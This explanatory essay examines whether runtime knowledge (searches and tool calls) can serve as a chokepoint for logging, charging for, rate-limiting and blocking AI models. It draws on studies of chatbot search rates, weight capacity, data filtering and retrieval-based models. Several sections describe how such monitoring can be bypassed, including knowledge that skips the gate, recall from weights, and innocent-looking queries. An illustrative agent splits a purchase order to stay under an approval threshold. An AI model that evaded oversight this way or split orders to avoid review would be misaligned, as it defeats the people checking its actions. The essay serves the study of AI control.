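# Knowledge fetched at runtime as a chokepoint for logging, monitoring and limiting AI models

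## What does it mean to call runtime knowledge a chokepoint?

A language model, a program that writes text, can draw on two kinds of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the model can recall it without consulting an outside source. Runtime knowledge reaches the model while it works, from the user's prompt, a web search, a document, or the output of a program it has run. For example, a model usually draws on its weights to state the boiling point of ethanol, but it has to get this morning's copper price at runtime.

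A chokepoint is a place that an activity must pass through and where someone can observe, limit or stop it. Runtime knowledge might be a useful chokepoint for AI safety because a model has to request it. Before a web page can influence a model's work, software must receive a request, fetch the page and return the text. Whoever runs that software can record the request, charge for it, slow it down or refuse it. A model that recalls something from its training sends no such request. The idea has most appeal for a model whose developers have deliberately withheld knowledge of some subject, such as how institutions and infrastructure work, because the model would have to look that subject up through requests that others can see.

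### Why recall offers no such place

A model produces each fragment of text by running everything in its context through a long series of calculations, called a forward pass, and it recalls stored facts somewhere in that pass. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) reviews research that ties particular facts to particular parameters, and notes that this research does not explain how a question leads the model to a stored fact during an ordinary forward pass. An observer can record the question and the answer, but the steps between them are only arithmetic, with no separate event that a log could list as "looked up the purchasing rules".

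Inspecting the weights directly does not help much either. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the question of where in the weights a user's birthday might be. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), a fact loses its link to its source once it is in the weights, so nobody can cite it, audit it or cleanly retract it.

Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, and reading it sometimes shows when a model is recalling a fact. However, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the right reasoning for recall is whatever elicits the memory, and that it need not make sense to a human reader. A model can also use a fact without writing it down first.

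An operator can log, price or block a model's answers, whatever knowledge they draw on, but by then it is too late to control what the model knows.

### An assistant that does not know how cities buy things

A hypothetical AI assistant helps design materials. Its developers trained it on chemistry, physics and engineering, and used data filtering (removing chosen material from the training data) to exclude as much as they could about how institutions work. A user asks it for a better sealant for a city's bridges and for help getting a trial batch bought. The assistant runs as an agent, which means the model repeatedly chooses what to look up or do and reads the result until the task ends.

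The model knows a lot about polymers but nothing about purchasing, so it looks up how the city buys goods, who approves purchases for bridge maintenance, and above what sum an order needs a second signature.

Suppliers, journalists and the city's own staff ask these three questions all the time, and the answers may well be on a public website. But together, the answers explain how to get something done: whom to approach, which form to use, and how large an order one official can approve alone. If that limit is $10,000, an agent could ask the same three questions to help a small supplier submit the right paperwork, or to split a $40,000 order into five orders of $8,000 that no second person reviews.

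### One tool call, step by step

When the assistant looks up the signature rule, it makes a tool call, a structured request that outside software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same exchange for its models.

The software around the model, called its harness, first gives it the task and a list of available tools, with a description of each tool and its required input format. The model works on the task until it reaches something it cannot answer well from memory. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), every search starts at this point, when the model judges that the knowledge stored in its parameters is not enough. Nobody outside the model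 sees that judgment unless a request follows. If the model wrongly concludes that it already knows enough, it continues without making a request.

To search, the model outputs the name of the search tool and a query, such as "city purchasing second signature threshold". This request is only text, so nothing is fetched until the harness reads it and runs the search. The harness then adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again, with the task, the request and the results all in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The model either outputs another request or finishes. The developer's own code does the fetching for some tools, but Anthropic's servers do it for web search and may run several searches before the developer receives anything.

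*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the exchange therefore crosses a boundary twice, once as a request and once as a response. Software can deny the request, hold it for approval or narrow it. It can also drop records from the response or mask details before the model sees them.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* shows how ordinary these controls have become:

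- **Record.** The developer ordinarily gets back the query and the address, title and age of each page found, with the page text in encrypted form. Stored, this is the beginning of a retrieval log.
- **Charge.** A thousand searches cost $10, and Anthropic also bills the text that the results add to the context. The three purchasing questions, at one search each, would cost three cents plus that text.
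- **Delay.** The model's output pauses while a search runs. A rate limit, which caps requests per unit of time, makes further searches fail once the developer exceeds it.
- **Refusal.** The developer can cap the number of searches in a turn, which is a simple call budget, or restrict searches to named sites. A list containing only materials-science journals would shut out the city's website altogether.

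Developers can also add their own check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook that makes the harness wait for a policy decision before it carries out any call, and lists working versions for several agent products, including Cursor and Claude Code. Because the hook is in the harness, outside the model, a call still has to pass the check even if hostile text on a web page led the model to request it.

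Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda Data, tested such a gate on agents built from four models, using mock versions of two business systems. They counted a failure whenever protected data entered the agent's context or its answer, or a forbidden action went through. In their main comparison, adding the gate to written instructions cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share they completed both usefully and safely rose. This is strong evidence that a gate can hold back data that someone has marked in advance. It is weaker evidence for the purchasing example, where the facts are public and nobody has marked them.

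### Where the idea comes from

The argument joins two older proposals, one about keeping AI systems ignorant and one about keeping records of what they do.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested "knowledge metering". Developers would first produce a very capable learner with as little content as possible. They would then teach copies of it narrow specialties from audited material, and restart each copy from a saved state so that it could not accumulate knowledge from its tasks. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discussed "STEM AI", a model trained only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics to avoid the dangers of a system that models humans. The materials-design assistant is a less ambitious version of both ideas.

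The record-keeping side of the idea draws heavily on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), which examines three ways to help governments, companies and the public find out where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used: identifiers that mark an agent's actions as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An activity log records certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and can note when the agent used an outside tool and what the tool returned. Both the company that runs the agent and the provider of the tool could keep one. The logs would help people trace harm to its source after an incident and learn about effects too slow or too scattered to notice at the time. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, partly because a detailed log of an agent's work may also record its user's life in detail.

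When *Governing AI Agents* (2025) was written, some frameworks for building agents already logged certain actions. The paper observed that developers can design AI agents, unlike human ones, to record their own activities automatically, but it judged that visibility was still limited. Engineering practice has since moved toward the tool boundary. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on company servers, treats that boundary as the most important point of control, logs every call there and sets rate limits for each agent, tool and session.

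Most of this work concerns what agents do, such as changing files, sending messages and leaking secrets. Treating runtime knowledge as a chokepoint means using the same mechanisms to govern what agents learn, which is much more ambitious.

### Four conditions

For the purchasing example to work as its designers hope, four things must be true. The assistant must lack the knowledge it needs (necessity). That knowledge must reach it only through an interface that someone controls (passage). A reader of the record must be able to tell what the assistant learned or was looking for (legibility). And someone must act on what the record shows soon enough to make a difference (response).

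Drexler gives the best reason to think that *necessity* can hold. Some facts are accidents of history that no amount of intelligence can deduce from unrelated material. His example is vocabulary, since a learner that has never met a language cannot guess its words. The sum at which a city requires a second signature likewise can't be deduced from polymer chemistry. Even a model with ordinary training may have to look up parts of the answer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists organization structures among the things that change too fast for weights to hold reliably.

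The general pattern, that large organizations want extra approval for large purchases, is stable, widely known and easy to infer. An agent that knows this much can keep its orders small without ever learning the exact limit. Drexler conceded that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of everyday world knowledge. Similarly, in tests by Millstone and colleagues, four final answers contained an exact protected value that had never entered the agent's context. If necessity fails, an operator who finds no purchasing queries in the log cannot tell whether the assistant lacked the knowledge or had no need to look it up, even if the log is accurate.

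*Passage* can fail even when the assistant lacks the knowledge a task requires. The user might paste the city's purchasing manual into the prompt, which also supplies knowledge at runtime but leaves no entry in a log of searches. Millstone and colleagues say that their system works only if every relevant call goes through the gate, and that their guarantees do not cover anything the model learned elsewhere. Chan and colleagues raised a larger version of the problem. People can download a model and run it on their own hardware, where no company stands between the agent and its tools. When knowledge bypasses the gate, the log still looks complete, so the operator cannot take a missing entry as evidence that the model never received the information.

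Suppose all three purchasing queries go through the gate and are logged. *Legibility* then depends on whether anyone can see more in them than routine questions about municipal procedure. The honest supplier and the order-splitter leave the same three log entries. Without legibility, query monitoring (the review of requests, by software or people, for a worrying purpose) is of little use. A call budget or a rate limit still restricts how much an agent can gather, because it only counts requests, but it then restricts harmless users as much as dangerous ones.

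*Response* depends on timing. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Zhou and colleagues describe harnesses that ask for approval before each consequential action, others that let the agent act and show a person the results afterward, and others that run freely until a risk signal stops them. Chan and colleagues note that real-time monitoring finds only problems that someone can recognize in real time, so it suits clear rules better than subtle patterns. A sequence of innocent questions is a very subtle pattern, and so is hard to catch this way. If nobody reacts until the orders have gone through, the log has not limited anything, though it can still show an investigator how it happened, which is what activity logs were originally for.

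Timing matters more when a gate controls knowledge than when it controls many other things. An operator who becomes suspicious at the third question can refuse the fourth, but the answers to the first three are already in the context window. The operator can end the session and discard that text, which is not possible with knowledge in the weights, but this works only if the assistant has not saved its notes elsewhere or passed them on.

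## How much of what a model uses is fetched rather than remembered?

The necessity condition is easiest to test on ordinary models, from which nobody has tried to withhold knowledge. If such a model answers mostly from its weights, even a complete record of its searches covers little of the knowledge it uses. The most detailed evidence comes from Amani and colleagues, who examined real conversations with four chatbots and then gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models.

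### How often chatbots search

European data-protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an online service holds about them. The researchers recruited 613 people who used this right to obtain their histories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek and then donated a total of 171,264 conversations. The files also show the search queries, the pages returned and the pages the chatbot cited, where the platform's export includes them.

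A turn is one prompt and the reply to it. ChatGPT searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 turns, about 6%, and the other three searched less often. The last two columns below are averages for turns that included a search.

| Chatbot | Turns | Turns with a search | Share | Queries per prompt | Pages returned per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 690,754 | 42,273 | 6.1% | 3.1 | 43 |
| Grok | 53,840 | 3,004 | 5.6% | 4.6 | 41 |
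| DeepSeek | 36,020 | 1,730 | 4.8% | 2.6 | 14 |
| Claude | 64,354 | 1,696 | 2.6% | 1.8 | 17 |

These shares understate how often chatbots search now. ChatGPT's records go back to at least 2023, when it rarely used any tool, and the share of turns with a search has risen over time on all four platforms. On each platform where the researchers could separate the data by model, the models that reason at length before answering searched more often than the others. Questions about travel, weather and shopping led to many searches, while questions about programming, mathematics and language led to few.

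The 94% of ChatGPT turns without a search are an upper limit on how often it answered from memory alone. The true figure is probably well below that, because some requests, such as shortening an email, need hardly any facts, and in others the user supplies the facts, for example by pasting in a contract.

### The same prompts, very different logs

The four groups of users asked different things, so the donated chats cannot show whether one model searches more readily than another. To compare the models, the team sent the same 1,000 opening prompts from the ChatGPT conversations to each company's model through its API. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

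The team picked half of the prompts because ChatGPT had originally searched to answer them, so none of these rates shows how often a model searches in ordinary use. The differences between models are more important. On at least 685 of the prompts, Claude left a query in the record and GPT-5.3-chat left none. An operator who compared the two logs would see a large difference in what the models looked up, even though their users had asked for the same things.

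Part of the gap could come from the harness, which usually includes instructions about when to search. Amani and colleagues tested this on three OpenAI models whose instructions other people had extracted and published. They gave each model the search instructions written for the others and ran the 1,000 prompts again. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with the more cautious ones written for GPT-5.3-chat. o4-mini's instructions urge a model to err on the side of too much browsing, but giving them to GPT-5.3-chat increased the number of prompts on which it searched only from 140 to 169. GPT-4.1-mini searched on between 407 and 440 prompts, whichever instructions it had.

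Under identical instructions, o4-mini still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Telling a model to look things up therefore makes its knowledge only somewhat more visible, because a model that tends to answer from memory mostly keeps doing so.

To test whether the searches supplied anything the models lacked, the researchers reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off, and had another model rate the answers out of five. Without search, average factual accuracy fell from 3.50 to 2.81 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.13 to 2.50 for DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 3.81 to 3.30 for Grok-4.3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. These ratings are rough, because on a sample of 30 answers the judge model's accuracy score was within one point of the human raters' median only two-thirds of the time. Still, it seems that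 GPT-5.3-chat searched mainly when it needed to, while many of Claude's searches fetched things it could have recalled about as well.

### What the answers rest on

Even after a search, a model may draw little of its answer from the results. Amani and colleagues measured this by splitting replies into single claims, downloading the pages each search returned, and using a model to judge whether any page supported each claim. The citation placed right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform or model. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the reply never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims were not supported by any retrieved page.

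ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages it got back, and Grok cited under 2%, so a reader who sees only the finished answer can't see most of the pages the model received. A record of search results would catch much of this uncited material, but not all of it.

The claims that matched no page are the most likely to have come from the model's weights. They were also less accurate than the rest, as one would expect if the model was filling gaps from an imperfect memory. On ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of five for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them.

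But a claim can end up in this group for other reasons. The user may have mentioned the fact earlier in the conversation. The model may have combined two pages to reach a conclusion that neither states. A page may have changed since the search, or blocked the researchers' download. The judge also makes mistakes, although it agreed with human annotators on 93% of a small sample. Amani and colleagues therefore describe these claims only as potentially coming from the weights.

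It is just as easy to mistake remembered knowledge for fetched knowledge. A claim that matches a fetched page may still have come from memory, if the model already knew the fact and searched only to confirm it. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) notes that models can also ignore retrieved text or blend it with what they have memorized.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that models often search for confirmation. It starts with BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require long web searches. With all tools switched off and four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5%, and most of the other models answered between 20% and 26%. The researchers then gave agents a searchable collection of documents and traced where the key information in each query had first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries looked for something that came from the model's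 own reasoning rather than from a page it had retrieved. The share passed 60% in the later rounds of a search.

In a further test, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search tool running. The average score fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% that the same models scored without search. Apparently the agents guessed an answer, found no support for it, and dropped correct guesses because of irrelevant documents.

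When a query starts from the model's own guess, a checkpoint can show the operator that guess, which may be useful. But refusing the query would not remove the knowledge, because it was already in the weights. At most, a refusal would leave the model less confident in its answer.

These puzzles differ from everyday chat, where Amani and colleagues found that most words in a query came from the user's prompt or the earlier conversation. An assistant that looks up a city's purchasing rules on request is closer to everyday chat, while an agent on a long investigation of its own is closer to the puzzles.

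### How much the weights can hold

Counting searches shows what models do on typical prompts. Another approach is to compare how much knowledge the weights can store with how much an agent can read in a single session.

The standard unit of information is the bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fact drawn from *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits, and a university drawn from a list of 300 takes about 8. Adding a birth city, a field of study and an employer brings the total to about 47 bits per person.

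Allen-Zhu and Li measured how accurately a trained model reproduced these facts and from that calculated the minimum amount of information it must have stored. They found about 2 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) across models of many sizes and several designs. At that rate, the five facts about one person take up about 23 parameters. The models could also use the facts to answer questions in new wording, so they had not just memorized the sentences.

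Capacity reaches 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it falls to 1 bit. Storing each parameter in 4 bits of memory to save space lowers capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each piece of text, holds about 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. Poor training data reduced capacity the most. When seven-eighths of the training text was worthless and each useful fact appeared only 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold. Marking the useful text with its source, such as a web address, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

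Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorizing them. This isolates memorization, but remembering a random string is not the same as being able to use a fact, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate of factual knowledge.

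In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. In their tests, single-layer models memorized up to 49,920 random facts perfectly, and the necessary width of the network grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But every person or thing in the data had its own row in the model's vocabulary table, and at the largest size that table made up 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, with signs of levelling off, which so far supports the older figure more than it overturns it.

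*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers indirect evidence on whether the figure carries over to large commercial models. Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year a minor institution opened, and tried them on 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of size. Newer models had no measurable advantage over older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Better training does not seem to have raised the limit on stored facts, so developers who want a model to know more still have to make it larger.

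### A trillion parameters against a million tokens

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters, which is within the range Li tested, works as an agent and fetches a million tokens of English in one task. A token is the fragment of text a model reads or writes at one time, and a million of them make about 700,000 words, the length of seven or eight novels.

- **Weights:** 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bits = 2 trillion bits.
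- **Fetched text:** 1,000,000 tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit = 4 million bits.

The weights could hold 2 trillion bits, 500,000 times as much as the agent fetched. The agent would have to read 500 billion tokens to take in that much.

The estimate of one bit per character is low for an alphabet of 26 letters because English is very predictable, and a letter that a reader could have guessed carries little information. The estimate goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who asked people to guess the next letter of a text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, repeated the exercise with a language model on 925 short stories and got the equivalent of 3.7 bits per token, or 3.7 million bits per million tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, put a token at four to five characters.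 They found that many kinds of text become steadily more predictable over at least 10,000 characters, so one bit per character is probably too high for long documents. Older estimates collected in *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) range from 0.6 to 1.77 bits per character.

Given these uncertainties, the weights could hold between about 80,000 and 1.5 million times as much information as the fetched text. The low figure pairs the lowest capacity (0.7 bits per parameter) with the densest text (1.77 bits per character, five characters per token), and the high figure pairs the opposite extremes. Even if the twentyfold loss from poor training data applied in full, leaving 0.05 bits per parameter, the weights could still hold 12,500 times as much as the fetched text.

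A deeper problem is that the two sides of the comparison count different things. The figure for the weights covers facts, while the figure for the text covers everything unpredictable in it, including the choice of words. A fairer comparison can use Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together, about 20.5 billion words, contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about two-thirds of a bit per word. At that rate, 700,000 fetched words carry less than half a million bits of knowledge, and the ratio grows to more than four million to one.

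All of these ratios compare the weights' maximum capacity with a single task. The weights could hold two trillion bits under good conditions, but a real model also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and other skills, and any one task uses only a small fraction of what the weights contain. The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful a fact is. If the sum above which a city requires a second signature is one of 16 equally likely round figures, learning it takes 4 bits, yet those 4 bits may matter more than everything the model knows about polymers to somebody trying to split an order to stay below that sum.

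### What share a checkpoint can see

Monitoring a million tokens of fetched text covers a volume of information equal to about 0.0002% of what a trillion-parameter model could already store. This is the right figure for judging whether runtime controls govern what a general model knows, and they clearly do not, unless its developers have designed it to hold fewer facts.

For everyday answers the share is larger but still small. ChatGPT searched in about 6% of the donated turns, and at most 80% to 85% of the claims in the replies that followed matched a retrieved page. If replies with and without a search contained equally many claims, about 5% of all claims would have matched a page that ChatGPT fetched. The share must be higher today because searching has become more common, but it would have to grow many times over before a checkpoint on searches covered most of what chatbots tell people.

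For agents, by contrast, *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that tool results took up the largest share of the context window and kept growing as the work went on. The finding comes from records of real agent work by models including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All of that text would pass through a checkpoint at the tool boundary. But much of it is code, file paths and other output from the task itself, and an agent still needs the knowledge in its weights to make sense of it.

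The share also depends heavily on the kind of fact. *LiveBrowseComp* consists of 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. Without tools, every model tested answered fewer than 2% of them. Models can also lack older facts. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers had been cited only 10 to 50 times.

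A city's current signature limit probably belongs with these facts, though an ordinary model could explain from memory why cities set such limits and how auditors look for split orders.

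## Can a model be built so that it has to look things up?

An ordinary model answers mostly from its weights because its developers trained it on almost any text they could collect. Developers who want a model to fetch more of what it uses can filter a subject out of the training text, or keep facts in a separate database and train the model to retrieve them. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small models, and both can make a model depend on outside text for particular facts. It is much less clear that either could keep a model from learning how organizations work in general.

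### Removing a subject from the training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of data filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. They then tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, meaning fairly harmless facts from the same fields as the dangerous ones.

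Their filter has two stages. The first searches each training document for technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. Over 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stay in without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model classifies the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. The two stages together took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8% of the main training set's documents.

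The filtered models did no better than chance on the proxy questions when they could not compare the answer options side by side. Their general knowledge outside biology was not noticeably worse. They also resisted relearning the missing material through up to 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

The team then ran an open-book test. Another model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the context window, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

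Filtering is not a complete safeguard, because anyone who gives a filtered model the right page gives it the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defenses. One of these is circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It kept models from answering correctly even when they were given the abstract. But no defense the researchers tried withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the documents.

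The open-book result supports the chokepoint argument because the filtered models needed the abstract, and an abstract has to arrive at runtime, where software can record or block it. But the test covers only part of what the argument needs. The researchers supplied the right abstract, so the models did not have to find it, and picking an answer out of a short passage is far easier than piecing together a plan from many documents.

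### Opening the database only to some people

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this weakness by putting sensitive material in a database and connecting the model to it only when a trusted user is asking. For example, the model could consult virology files for a vaccine researcher but not for an anonymous customer.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest a variant with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They found that a developer could train the filtered model on the missing material later with fairly little compute. The database seems better suited to monitoring, because each use produces a request and the company can withdraw access at any time, whereas the fully capable model would recall the same material without leaving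 a record.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this approach. If a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could often find it with the same tool, so the model gives the person little extra help and refusing its searches prevents little harm. The city's purchasing rules, for example, are public, so a person can look them up without the model. A restricted database is useful only for material that is hard to find elsewhere.

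The objection is weaker if the worry is about what the model itself might do, because an agent has only the tools its harness provides, whereas a person whose query is blocked in one search tool can open another.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering whole documents is crude. A news report about a war may contain two sentences about a disease, and the developer must either discard the whole report or leave the two sentences in. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents.

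They therefore filtered individual tokens, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, the closest neighboring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text, and the researchers either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation only about thirtyfold. Both methods worked better on larger models, at least within this range.

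In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by using the removed medical documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In this method, called suppression, they took one training step in the opposite direction on those documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, it took 2.09 million tokens after suppression, 0.23 million after token filtering and 0.10 million after document filtering.

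Relearning was thus about 20 times slower with suppression than with document filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little, about twice what the hypothetical agent in the previous section read in one task.

These figures probably differ from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which improves its predictions, without learning many medical facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge. Neither result is a general measure of how long a model's ignorance lasts, and both matter mainly for models that people can download and retrain.

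The newer methods do not change the open-book result. Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples the filter missed, or from a few examples fetched with a search tool. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that lacks the background would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, and a monitor could read that reasoning. If they are right, removing knowledge from a model would make its reasoning easier to monitor, as well as its searches.

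### Ignorance does not make a model search

A model that lacks a fact may make one up. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, one answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. If that model's log contained no medical searches, an operator could correctly conclude that it had fetched nothing, but it would still have given medical advice.

So developers also have to train the model to notice what it is missing, which looks feasible when the missing knowledge is a whole field, such as medicine. Rathi and Radford could tell from the internal activity of their filtered models whether a token was medical, almost as reliably as with unfiltered models. They also trained the models to refuse health questions. The model trained with placeholders refused these about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions.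 The same signal could presumably trigger a search instead of a refusal.

The signal is coarse, however. The filtered models were bad at telling one branch of medicine from another, probably because all of medicine was equally unfamiliar to them. A materials-design assistant might detect that a question is about institutions without identifying which part of the answer it lacks.

### Keeping facts in a database

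The second approach makes looking things up part of how the model writes. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built a kind of model that they have since renamed the limited memory language model, or LMLM. It works as follows:

1. **Extracting facts.** A language model goes through the training text and turns specific facts into an entity, a relation and a value. From a sentence about Napoleon's birth it might take "Napoleon", "birth date" and "August 15, 1769". The values go into a database, where the entity and the relation serve as the address.
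2. **Rewriting the text.** Wherever such a fact appears in the training text, the researchers insert a lookup just before it, made up of the request and the value that the database returns.
3. **Training.** The new model learns to predict the rewritten text one token at a time, as usual, except that the returned values do not count toward its training loss (the error that training reduces). It gains nothing by memorizing Napoleon's birth date, but it does gain by learning to ask for it at the right moment.
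4. **Use.** When the finished model writes a lookup, software pauses it, finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value. The model then continues writing.

The team trained on about three billion tokens of Wikipedia and extracted 54.6 million facts. Their largest model, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9% for the share of correct claims in short biographies it wrote, after a penalty for very short answers. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%. LLaMA2-7B, about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%.

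An operator can make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors, and the model lost the deleted facts without getting worse at anything else they measured.

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a database of short text passages instead of strict triplets, so it can cover facts that do not fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. The database had about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and 2.2 billion once they added general web pages. With the Wikipedia database, a model with 360 million parameters answered 21.7% of a set of hard factual questions, which is more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores on the public leaderboard for that test. The ordinary model trained on the same text answered 1.3%.

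KARLA, by Crespin and colleagues, fine-tunes finished models instead of training new ones. It trains Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on about 37,000 synthetic paragraphs with lookups written into them, so that they learn to query YAGO, an existing database of 109 million facts. On questions about little-known people and things, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 16% to 79%.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect more models like these. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares memorizing facts with looking them up. The conference version, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory for Large Language Models*, proves that a model's parameter count limits the number of facts it can hold in its weights. A model with a lookup tool needs only a simple circuit to recall an unlimited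 number of facts. In controlled experiments, models that looked facts up consistently beat models that memorized them.

Developers therefore have a commercial reason to move facts out of the weights, whatever they think about monitoring. But the proof shows only that a model can rely on lookups. A large model with a search tool can still memorize a great deal.

### What happens when the lookups stop

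The most important test of a chokepoint is to switch the database off. If the model depends on its lookups, its accuracy should fall below that of an ordinary model, which could memorize the facts during training. The scores below are percentages, comparable within a row but not between systems, because the tests and training differ.

| System | Test | Ordinary model | Lookups on | Lookups off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
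| LMLM, 382 million parameters | Writing biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | Completing factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | Trivia questions | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million parameters | Questions on a mix of known and obscure subjects | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| KARLA, 8 billion parameters | Questions on little-known subjects | 27.3 | 80.6 | 27.2 |

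LMLM and Co-LMLM pass this test in part. Without their databases, they complete fewer statements and answer fewer trivia questions than ordinary models do, so some knowledge has moved out of the weights, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some remains. On the other two tests, the ordinary models had so little knowledge that there was not much to move. These models are too small to show whether a model with a trillion parameters would also leave its facts in the database.

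KARLA fails the test completely. Without its database it does as well as the original Qwen3 model, because its weights still contain all of Qwen3's knowledge. Crespin and colleagues intended this, and made a tenth of the lookups in the training text fail so that the model would learn to fall back on its weights. This makes the product more helpful, but if an operator refuses a lookup, the model still answers from its weights, often wrongly.

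KARLA does give an operator control over what the model asserts. In one experiment, Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 entities with those of other entities of the same type, for example giving Paris the population and area of London. The version with 4 billion parameters gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time. When the researchers put the same altered facts into an ordinary model's context window, it gave the altered answer 87.3% of the time. It did so least often for famous subjects, where its own memory was presumably strongest.

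### Are the queries readable?

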